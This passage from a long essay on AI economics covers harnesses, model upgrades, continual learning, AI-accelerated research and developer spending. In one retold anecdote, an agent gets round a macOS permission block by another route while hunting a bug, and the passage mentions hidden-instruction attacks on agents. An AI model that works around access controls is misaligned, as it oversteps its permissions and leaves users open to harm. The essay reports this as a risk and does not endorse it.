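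Lee and colleagues draw a different lesson from the pattern Sutton described. They expect general-purpose agents to beat people at designing harnesses, as their automated search did on Terminal-Bench. If so, harnesses will remain, but people will write less of them. Ursekar and colleagues found that, across releases spanning eight months, each developer's newer models were generally better at improving harnesses than its older ones. A company that wanted better harnesses would then have a reason to train or buy a smarter model first.

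### A $12 scrollbar

Simon Willison's *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (2026), which Raffel retells, contains a good example of a model building its own harness. The bug was an unwanted scrollbar in a text box. Willison gave Claude Fable 5 a screenshot and a one-line request, then went off to do something else.

Fable worked out how to run the application and opened it in the browsers provided by Playwright, a standard testing tool, but none of them reproduced the bug. It then found that Willison normally used Safari and wrote a test page to open there. It had no tool for capturing a Safari window, so it wrote a short program to find the window's ID and passed that to the Mac's screenshot command. It also added code to the application that simulated a key press to open the right menu, and wrote a small web server to receive the text box's measurements from the page.

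Giving a weaker model the right tools in advance, as Raffel suggests, would have been difficult. The obvious tool had failed, and nobody knew which others the job required until Fable investigated.

The end of the story is more favourable to Raffel. Fable triggered a safety restriction before it had finished, so Claude Code switched to the less capable Opus 4.8. Opus could read all of Fable's work, kept using the same tricks, and found and tested the fix. A weaker model could therefore finish the job with tools a stronger one had made, although nobody tested whether Opus could have made them itself.

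At list prices the session would have cost about $12, which is a lot for two lines of code but equals about seven minutes' pay for a programmer at $100 an hour. The cost would matter more if Fable reinvented its tools for every bug. Willison avoided this by having Opus write a report of the methods, with working examples, that other models can use, so what the expensive model improvised becomes part of a cheaper model's harness.

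### The drop-in remote worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took this idea much further in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected something like a "drop-in remote worker" by around 2027. This agent would join a company like a new employee, use the same chat and office software as everyone else, and work on projects independently. Companies would need far less special software for it than for a chatbot. He thought many would therefore still be struggling to integrate weaker models when the drop-in worker arrived, and that the economic value of AI might jump.

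His deadline hasn't passed, and part of the forecast already looks right. Fable operated a Mac and three browsers without anyone connecting them for it, and it worked on an unfamiliar testing problem. But an employee also has to be reliable at the whole job, and none of the models Epoch AI tried on its own work met the standard it sets for employees.

Even an AI that could perfectly replace an employee would need some integration, because human employees do. A new accountant has a degree and can use a spreadsheet, but still needs a password, a contract, someone to explain what the company wants, and a manager who is responsible for the result.

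### What a model can't give itself

A smarter model can take over most of the technical work of integration. If the cleaning company that wants to bid to clean a city's schools keeps its wage records in an old payroll program, a capable model can write code to extract them. If the program doesn't let other software connect to it, the model can operate it through the screen as a person would. Software companies now sell connectors that extract data from particular programs, but models will probably make many of these unnecessary.

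A model still can't grant itself permission, and the controls on it can matter more as it gets smarter. A weak model may be safe with loose permissions because it wouldn't find ways around them. When Fable tried to identify a browser window, the Mac blocked the attempt because the program Fable was using lacked the necessary access, and Fable found another way. This did Willison no harm, but he concluded that he needed to restrict what the agent could do, since someone who tricked it with hidden instructions could use the same ingenuity to harm him.

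A model also cannot take legal responsibility. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because its website's chatbot had given them wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Intelligence can't replace private information either. If only the cleaning company's manager knows that two of its best supervisors are about to leave, a model can't work that out from the payroll. A smarter model will write better questions for the manager, but the manager has to be willing to answer them.

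A good model might infer some of the owner's wishes from earlier bids, such as a preference for a safe profit over a large contract. But the owner may be willing to lose money on the schools to get a foothold in the city, or may not have decided. If the owner hasn't decided, even the best model can only set out the choice clearly. That takes both a model that understands the business and an interface that gets the owner to look at the choice before the bid goes in.

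## Would a model that was smart enough still need updating?

Suppose the cleaning company finds a model smart enough to prepare its bids and gives it all the records and permissions it needs. The company may still have to replace the model for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

A model's knowledge stops where its training data ends. If the city raises its minimum wage after that, the model will price the company's bids too low. A harness can let the model search for current facts, but the model has to identify a fact as possibly out of date before it searches. People also discover security faults after a model is released. Attackers hide instructions in documents to make agents reveal data, and they keep inventing new methods. The developer can block some of these in the harness, but may have to retrain the model to resist others.

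Speed and cost matter too. Engineers at the research firm SemiAnalysis moved reluctantly from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, which was slightly better but had no fast mode yet. SemiAnalysis reports that many of them would give up a little quality for answers 2.5 times as fast at six times the price. If a request normally takes five minutes and costs $1, the fast mode saves three minutes for an extra $5. The extra speed breaks even for a programmer who costs $100 an hour and would otherwise be waiting.

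A developer could meet all these needs with new models that were no smarter than the old ones. Customers might therefore keep replacing their models long after those models were smart enough for them.

### What it costs to change models

GitLab sells software for storing, testing and releasing code, and many of its features use other companies' models. Its *Model Migration Process*, a guide for GitLab developers, allows one to two weeks for a simple update, such as the one from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7. Adding a new supplier, or moving to a version that breaks existing code, takes one to two months or longer.

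One team connects the new model and checks that it works with GitLab's systems. The team behind each feature then tests the feature's prompts (the instructions sent to the model) and rewrites them if the new model responds differently. The move to Claude 3.7 required a new version of the prompts. The teams then switch on the new model for a small percentage of users, watch for problems, and gradually extend it to everyone.

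Frontier models keep the lead for only 41 days on average, by Tunguz's count. If GitLab made even a simple update each time the lead changed, it would spend between a sixth and a third of the year updating. Many customers on Vercel's gateway switch models much more easily, presumably because they have fewer features to test.

Suppose an update takes two engineers two weeks, or 160 hours, at $100 an hour. The new model has to earn an extra $16,000 before the next update. At Fin's original price of $0.99 per resolved conversation, a model that resolves one more conversation in every hundred has to handle about 1.6 million to earn that much. A company with fewer conversations than that would do better to keep the old model, even if the new one is smarter and costs no more to run. Coding agents could reduce the cost of updating by rewriting prompts and running tests, but somebody still has to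 decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable.

Customers of closed models can't always keep the model they use. When a supplier announces that it will withdraw a model, GitLab aims to finish replacing it at least two to four weeks before the cutoff, whether or not the replacement is better for its purposes. A company that runs an open-weight model itself can keep it for as long as it likes. Consumers sometimes don't want upgrades either. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and restored it for paying subscribers within days because so many people complained.

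### Learning on the job

A new employee who forgets to include travel time in one bid will probably remember it in the next, but a model won't learn from the same mistake because its developer freezes its parameters, or weights, before customers use it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a chatbot's apparent memory of a person is only notes that the harness stores. Continual learning would let a deployed system keep improving through its work.

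The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI's usefulness is limited mainly by models' inability to learn from experience. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), he describes spending over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These are short jobs that involve only language, so they should suit language models perfectly, but he rated the models five out of ten at them. His human editors became extremely good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked. He argues that people are so useful because they build up context and learn from their failures, and "not mainly" because of their raw intelligence.

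Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared if AI progress had stopped in June 2025.

If Patel is right, neither a smarter frozen model nor a better interface will fix the main problem. But his distinction between learning and intelligence depends partly on how we define intelligence. Chollet defines it in terms of turning experience into skill, and by that definition a model that learns nothing from its work lacks some intelligence.

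A practical objection, from Mowshowitz in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is that even frozen models could transform the economy, because people would build around what the models can do instead of giving up when the models don't fit a job designed for a human. The cleaning company, for instance, could keep a checklist and add to it after every lost bid. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that large contexts, good retrieval and capable models may be enough in practice, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

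Patel's experience gives this some support. After he had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, the model made good suggestions for the next ones, so it could learn within a session, but it had trouble keeping what it had learned. After Claude Code compressed a long session into a summary, it would often undo an improvement he had worked hard on with the model, because the summary left out the reason for it. Better notes would prevent some of these failures, but they would help less with knowledge that people can't easily put into words, such as what makes a clip funny.

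### Continual learning in 2026

In December 2025, Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that developers would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that matching humans at it might take another five to ten years. Research since then hasn't given much reason to expect human-level continual learning sooner.

Adding knowledge to a model is difficult. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 models on invented facts and tracked each fact through 20 to 100 later additions. Models trained on a bare statement of a fact could recite it but often couldn't use it. Training on varied restatements cut the gap between reciting and using from 27.4 percentage points to 5.4. The paper leaves open whether a model can accumulate knowledge this way.

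In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan instead had a model edit its own parameters. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that the 27-billion-parameter model examined maths problems it had failed and found an internal pattern that separated its finished answers from those that ran out of tokens. After weakening that pattern, it answered about 32 more of 490 new problems correctly, a gain of 6.6 percentage points. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may come to see the work as a major turning point.

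The edit corrected a bad habit, which is useful but still some way from learning a job. The model also had graded answers to learn from, whereas the cleaning company finds out only whether it won the contract, perhaps months later and without being sure why.

Companies would also have to trust a model that changes itself. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* warns that such a model might forget old skills or learn from poisoned data, and that its owner would need a way to undo the damage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model that learns while serving users can drift from the version its developer evaluated. GitLab's two weeks of testing would have to continue for as long as it used the model.

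If developers solved these problems, upgrading a model would be harder to distinguish from integrating it. After fifty bids, the cleaning company's model would have learned how long each school takes to clean and what the city's officials care about. It would be better at this work even though its developer had released nothing new. The company would have a strong reason not to switch, because even a smarter model would have to learn the business from the beginning.

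A developer could also combine what all the copies of its model had learned. Patel thinks a system that learned every job at once this way might quickly become superintelligent, even if training methods didn't improve further. But the cleaning company probably wouldn't want its rivals' copies to learn from its bids, so privacy concerns could keep much of this knowledge separate.

### The big world hypothesis

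Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and Khurram Javed give a more general reason why learning might never be finished. Their big world hypothesis, from a 2024 paper, is that in many problems the world is vastly larger than the agent. The agent can't observe everything that matters or store the best action for every situation, so it has to approximate. It does better if it keeps adjusting its approximation to the part of the world it is currently in.

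Suppose a supply costs $10 in term time and $6 in the holidays, and an agent has room to remember only one price. If it settles on the average of $8, it is always wrong by $2. If it updates its price after each invoice, it is wrong only when the season changes. An agent with more memory could learn the yearly pattern once and stop, but Javed and Sutton argue that in the real world no agent will ever be big enough. More powerful computers don't solve the problem, because other agents in the world use them too.

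The hypothesis means that no fixed system will do as well as possible, but one could still do well enough. A company might accept being wrong by $2, for example. The hypothesis also doesn't require a developer to keep releasing smarter models. The agent could stay up to date by changing its own parameters or, for some purposes, by keeping good notes.

### When AI does the upgrading

AI could also become smart enough that people no longer need to design its upgrades. In a 1965 essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and Good concluded that there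 would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. If the first new generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, any number of generations will fit into two years. If each takes 20% longer instead, the tenth alone takes more than five years. Good's argument holds only if the machines' research ability grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

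In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of that ability, choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. They gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research, with up to 40 hours on one powerful chip for each attempt. A separate coding agent ran all the experiments, so programming skill made little difference. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

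The quality of their final results improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' solutions and found none with a truly new component, but the human experts didn't produce any either. The more serious limitation is that every problem came with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance. The test also left out deciding which problems are worth solving, a skill that is hard to score because experts disagree about it. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of safety research proposals, labelled with experienced researchers' preferences, and estimates that human researchers agree with the labels only 77% of the time.

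Evidence from inside an AI company is more direct but harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses company data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if the estimate includes other companies' models.

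Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much researchers' output must have risen if the pace of progress has doubled. Some progress comes from more computing power, but METR is confident that this doesn't explain the acceleration, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods grows with the square root of researchers' output, so that output must be four to nine times as high. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve. However, the result is very sensitive to METR's estimate, and an acceleration of 1.1 times would require only a small increase in researchers' output.

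The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier mainly because of METR's finding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one of the two. Three months earlier, even the member with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several of those methods rely on the same estimate from one company.

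Even then, people might not be able to leave the work entirely to AI. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), Gusev and Bernal Neira told groups of agents to make progress in several scientific fields without giving them any ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced more than the two researchers could review in months. A developer that insisted on understanding each new model before building the next would have the same problem. Without that requirement, it would have to rely on AI to check AI, and Lifland and colleagues warn that companies aren't on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe.

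Raffel expects developers to stop scaling once more intelligence isn't worth its cost, but Good's argument implies that intelligence would grow faster once machines could design their successors. If AI also made each new model cheaper to develop, improvements too small to justify today's costs could become worth making. Some buyers might still have no use for them, but developers would have less reason to stop.

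## Are AI developers shifting effort from models to products?

A shift from models to products would mean that model research was getting a smaller share of developers' money, computing power and staff. Developers can do more work on products without reducing that share. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on model research and $1 billion on product development one year, and $20 billion and $2 billion the next. It has doubled its product spending and will have plenty of new features to announce, but model research has risen from 89% to 91% of the total.

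When customers use a model more, the company spends more on computing power to answer them, so research becomes a smaller share of its spending even if nobody has moved from research to products. The fairest comparison leaves out the cost of serving customers and sets spending on model research against spending on product development, but companies usually report these two together as research and development.

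### Plans for 2026

Judging by what companies announce, the shift has begun. "Raw intelligence won't be enough to make AI the greatest source of empowerment," Simo wrote in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, a version of the plan Simo had given OpenAI's staff. Under the plan, ChatGPT would remember people's goals, connect to the services they use and help without waiting for a request. OpenAI also wanted to provide businesses with the shared system for running and managing all their agents.

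But Simo also expected the year's models to get better at coding, making documents and spreadsheets, and remembering how an organisation works. Some of the product plans also require work on the models. A personality that each user can adjust, for example, depends largely on how OpenAI trains the model. Simo gave no figures for how the company would divide its money or staff, and someone who runs products would naturally write mostly about them.

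Nadella's prediction for 2026 is also limited to how companies will use AI. In a passage quoted by TechSpot, he wrote that "we will evolve from models to systems" in "deploying AI for real-world impact". Even if he is right, developers could keep training better models as fast as before.

Building a system can mean training a model. Jared Spataro, another Microsoft executive, called GPT-5 "a systems launch" because its main novelty was the router. He said this part of the system used to follow fixed rules, which OpenAI had replaced with a language model trained to coordinate other models and tools. OpenAI later removed the router for most ChatGPT users.

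In mid-2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was planning the biggest overhaul of ChatGPT since its launch. Siegler's *Chat is dead* takes its title from a senior employee's remark to the newspaper. OpenAI planned to give more resources to Codex, its coding product, and to add prompts that steer people towards coding tools, image generation and partners' apps such as Canva and Booking.com. It saw these prompts as a stopgap and intended to remove them over time, because it expected its models to get better at working out what users want.

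The Financial Times described the aim as selling higher-margin products before OpenAI goes public. OpenAI could have that aim without thinking its models are smart enough, because a company that needs tens of billions of dollars for research has good reason to earn more from the models it already has.

### Engineers inside client companies

The ventures that send engineers to work inside other companies are a more substantial commitment to integration. On 11 May, OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it majority-owns. The company has more than $4 billion of initial investment and 19 partners, which are investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators. Its engineers first identify where AI would be most valuable to a client and choose a few tasks with the client's managers. They then connect OpenAI's models to the client's data, tools and controls. The cleaning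 company needed this work for its bids, but a small company like that probably couldn't afford it.

OpenAI agreed to buy a consulting firm, Tomoro, to supply the first 150 or so specialists. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, which would bring the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Deployment Company, acquires Tomoro* notes that Anthropic has made a similar arrangement with private equity firms. Anthropic has also committed an initial $100 million to train and support the consultancies that install Claude for their clients, according to Sacra's investor profile *Anthropic*.

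These sums are small by the standards of AI spending, though they are large for consulting. If 500 engineers cost $500,000 a year each, the total would be $250 million a year. According to the leaked documents that Raffel cites, OpenAI's spending on training is roughly $10 billion a year, so $250 million would cover about nine days of it. The $4 billion is much more, but it is an initial investment, not an annual budget, and OpenAI plans to use some of it to buy more firms.

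OpenAI also presents the venture as a complement to better models. It tells clients that its engineers know how its models will develop and will build systems that improve as new models come out. If that works, a client who has paid for the integration will have more reason to want the next model.

### What Anthropic spends

The best evidence on spending is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before offering shares to the public, and an amendment filed a week later. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in these filings, so the filings deserve more trust than a blog post.

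Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of serving paying customers, was $2.4 billion, up 135%, as reported by Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Subtracting one from the other gives a rough figure for computing that didn't serve paying customers:

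| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion | 14-fold |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 3.8-fold |
| Cost of revenue | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion | 2.4-fold |
| Remaining computing | $1.3 billion | $6.5 billion | 5-fold |

The remaining computing rose from about 56% of the total to about 73%. Some of it probably served people who use Claude free, and some ran tools for Anthropic's staff. But Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that research accounts for most of the company's computing and puts the share that served customers at less than a third. Anthropic's use of computing therefore shifted towards research during a year in which its sales grew 14-fold.

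The company's spending on research computing grew fivefold, but its sales grew even faster, so that spending fell from $1.13 to 40 cents for every dollar of sales. The drop doesn't by itself show that the company turned from research to selling products.

Anthropic also spent at least twice as much on research and development as on sales in the first half of 2026. Kahn puts research and development at $9.7 billion. (Kahn describes this as computing and infrastructure, but it is more than Anthropic's whole computing bill, so it probably includes salaries.) Total operating costs were about $17 billion. Subtracting research and development and the cost of revenue leaves about $4.9 billion for sales, marketing, administration and everything else.

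These figures are an imperfect measure of model research because research and development normally includes product engineering. The $9.7 billion probably covers the people who build the Claude Code software as well as those who train the models. Product engineers need much less computing power than model researchers do, so the computing figures are a better measure of model research. But they can't show whether Anthropic has been hiring more people for product work than for model research.

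In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing, more than in the previous six months combined, according to Sacra. Of this, $5 billion went on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. *Anthropic, Amended*, by the consultancy Cape Fear Advisors (2026), describes these contracts as what Anthropic buys when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. If most of the extra demand came from customers, research's share of computing may have fallen again.

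Anthropic's stated plans show little sign of a shift away from models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the core of the company's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company warns it will lose to its rivals if it fails. In an amendment to the filing, Anthropic adds that it may "imminently" reach what its safety policy calls "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A company trying to sell shares has a reason to sound ambitious, but if Anthropic thought its models were nearly good enough, it would be unlikely to tell investors that it will lose to rivals unless it improves them faster.

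### $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic has also signed purchase agreements and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this is due in the year from October 2026 and about $447.5 billion before 2031, with almost all the rest due by 2045. The amount due before 2031 averages about $105 billion a year, compared with Anthropic's third-quarter spending rate of about $39 billion a year.

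Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of the total as conditional or open to cancellation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments that the total excludes.

These contracts are better evidence that Anthropic expects demand for AI to grow than that it expects demand for smarter AI to grow. A data centre that can train a new model can generally also serve an old one, so a company that expected customers to be satisfied with today's models but to use them 20 times as much might sign the same contracts. The contracts also put pressure on Anthropic to keep its customers, most of whom can cut their spending at little or no notice.

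### OpenAI and two Chinese developers

The figures for OpenAI are less detailed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion. These numbers come from the journalist Ed Zitron's report on OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, but there is no breakdown of that payment between training and serving. If the $10 billion that Raffel cites for training covers the same year, training made up about 30% of costs.

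*There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing* (Estrada, 2026) reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Its annualised revenue grew at nearly the same rate, from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. This would happen if OpenAI used the computing to serve paying customers or to train better models that attracted customers, and total capacity alone doesn't show which.

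Epoch AI found a clearer split in computing spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on computing for research and $38 million on computing for users. In the first half of that year, Z.ai spent $183 million for research and $9 million for users. Both spent most of their computing budget on research, but these figures predate the 2026 announcements, so they don't cover any shift since then.

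In the same accounts, staff cost much less than computing. Salaries and other expenses for all staff, including researchers and product engineers, made up 15% of MiniMax's spending and 23% of Z.ai's. A developer could therefore hire many product engineers with little change in the share of its spending that goes to model research. How these companies' best people divide their time may matter more than the money, but outsiders cannot easily tell.

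### The price war of 2026

*Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) reports that AI companies, after years of competing to have the best model, had turned to competing on cost by September 2026. On 22 September, OpenAI released new versions of its Sol and Luna models that cost top business customers half as much as the previous ones. The same day, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which it said cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5. xAI had launched Grok 4.7 as a bargain the day before, but it lost much of its price advantage within 24 hours.

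A company that halves its prices needs customers to use twice as much AI to earn the same revenue, and one that cuts them by 40% needs customers to use 67% more. Companies that make such cuts must either expect a lot of extra use or fear losing customers. Either way, they seem to think that many customers would choose a lower price over a smarter model. Mills cites a Citadel Securities report that lower prices are increasing use and that total spending on AI is rising.

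On Sacra's list, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, compared with $4 for Opus 5.5 and $2 for Sonnet 5.5, and output prices are in the same proportion. Anthropic evidently thinks some customers will pay five times as much for its best model as for Sonnet 5.5, and others won't. That matches the split between tokens and spending on OpenRouter and Vercel.

The price cuts have had a fairly small effect on Anthropic's revenue so far. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), lower prices and negotiated discounts took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue compared with the second quarter. If customers had used as much AI at the old prices, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Revenue had grown by 144% the previous quarter, so lower prices explain little of the slowdown.

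Mowshowitz's main explanation is model quality. People disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, and OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Mowshowitz also mentions that businesses may use less AI over the summer and that Fable's rules on keeping customers' data deterred some of them. If quality was the main reason, falling behind for a few months cost Anthropic more than the price cuts did, which is a strong incentive to keep working on models.

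### Cheaper models and smarter ones

Cutting prices also takes model research. DeepSeek had to design and train V4.1 Flash, which costs less than the company's previous flagship and, according to DeepSeek, beats it on several benchmarks. V4.1 Flash became the most used model on OpenRouter in September. A developer that followed Raffel's advice to shrink good-enough models could therefore spend as much on research as one trying to build the smartest model in the world, and their financial accounts would look alike.

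At least two developers were still advancing the frontier of model capabilities in the same months as they were cutting prices. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous high, set by GPT-6 Astra. That gain is about four months of progress at the usual rate. A week later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

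The index doesn't measure how much effort developers put into improving their models. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates imply that models would keep improving even on a constant budget, and AI now does some of the research. A company could therefore have moved people to products without hurting its scores. New models also reflect decisions made months earlier, so a shift in the second half of 2026 might not appear in the index until 2027.

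### Product companies that train models

Some companies are moving in the opposite direction, from products to models. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Sacra says companies do this to gain more control over their costs and the model's behavior while keeping their own customers. Fin did much the same when it trained Apex for customer service.

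For these companies, model work and product work are hard to separate. Programmers who use a coding tool accept some of its suggestions and reject others, and those choices can be valuable training data. Better training improves the product, which attracts more users. The developers of frontier models can do this too, since they have their own coding tools.

Model developers that sell products can lose some of their model business. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal. A company that buys a model from a competitor has to worry about more than how smart the model is, and one way to avoid this is to train its own.

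Growth in this kind of training could increase total spending on models without improving raw capability at the frontier. If 20 application companies each spent $50 million on training, they would spend $1 billion in total, but each would have started from a model that another developer had judged good enough to release. They also depend on those developers to keep releasing models. If Moonshot and its competitors stopped releasing open-weight models, Cursor would have to train a model from scratch, keep using an ageing one, or buy more from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose coding tools compete with its own.
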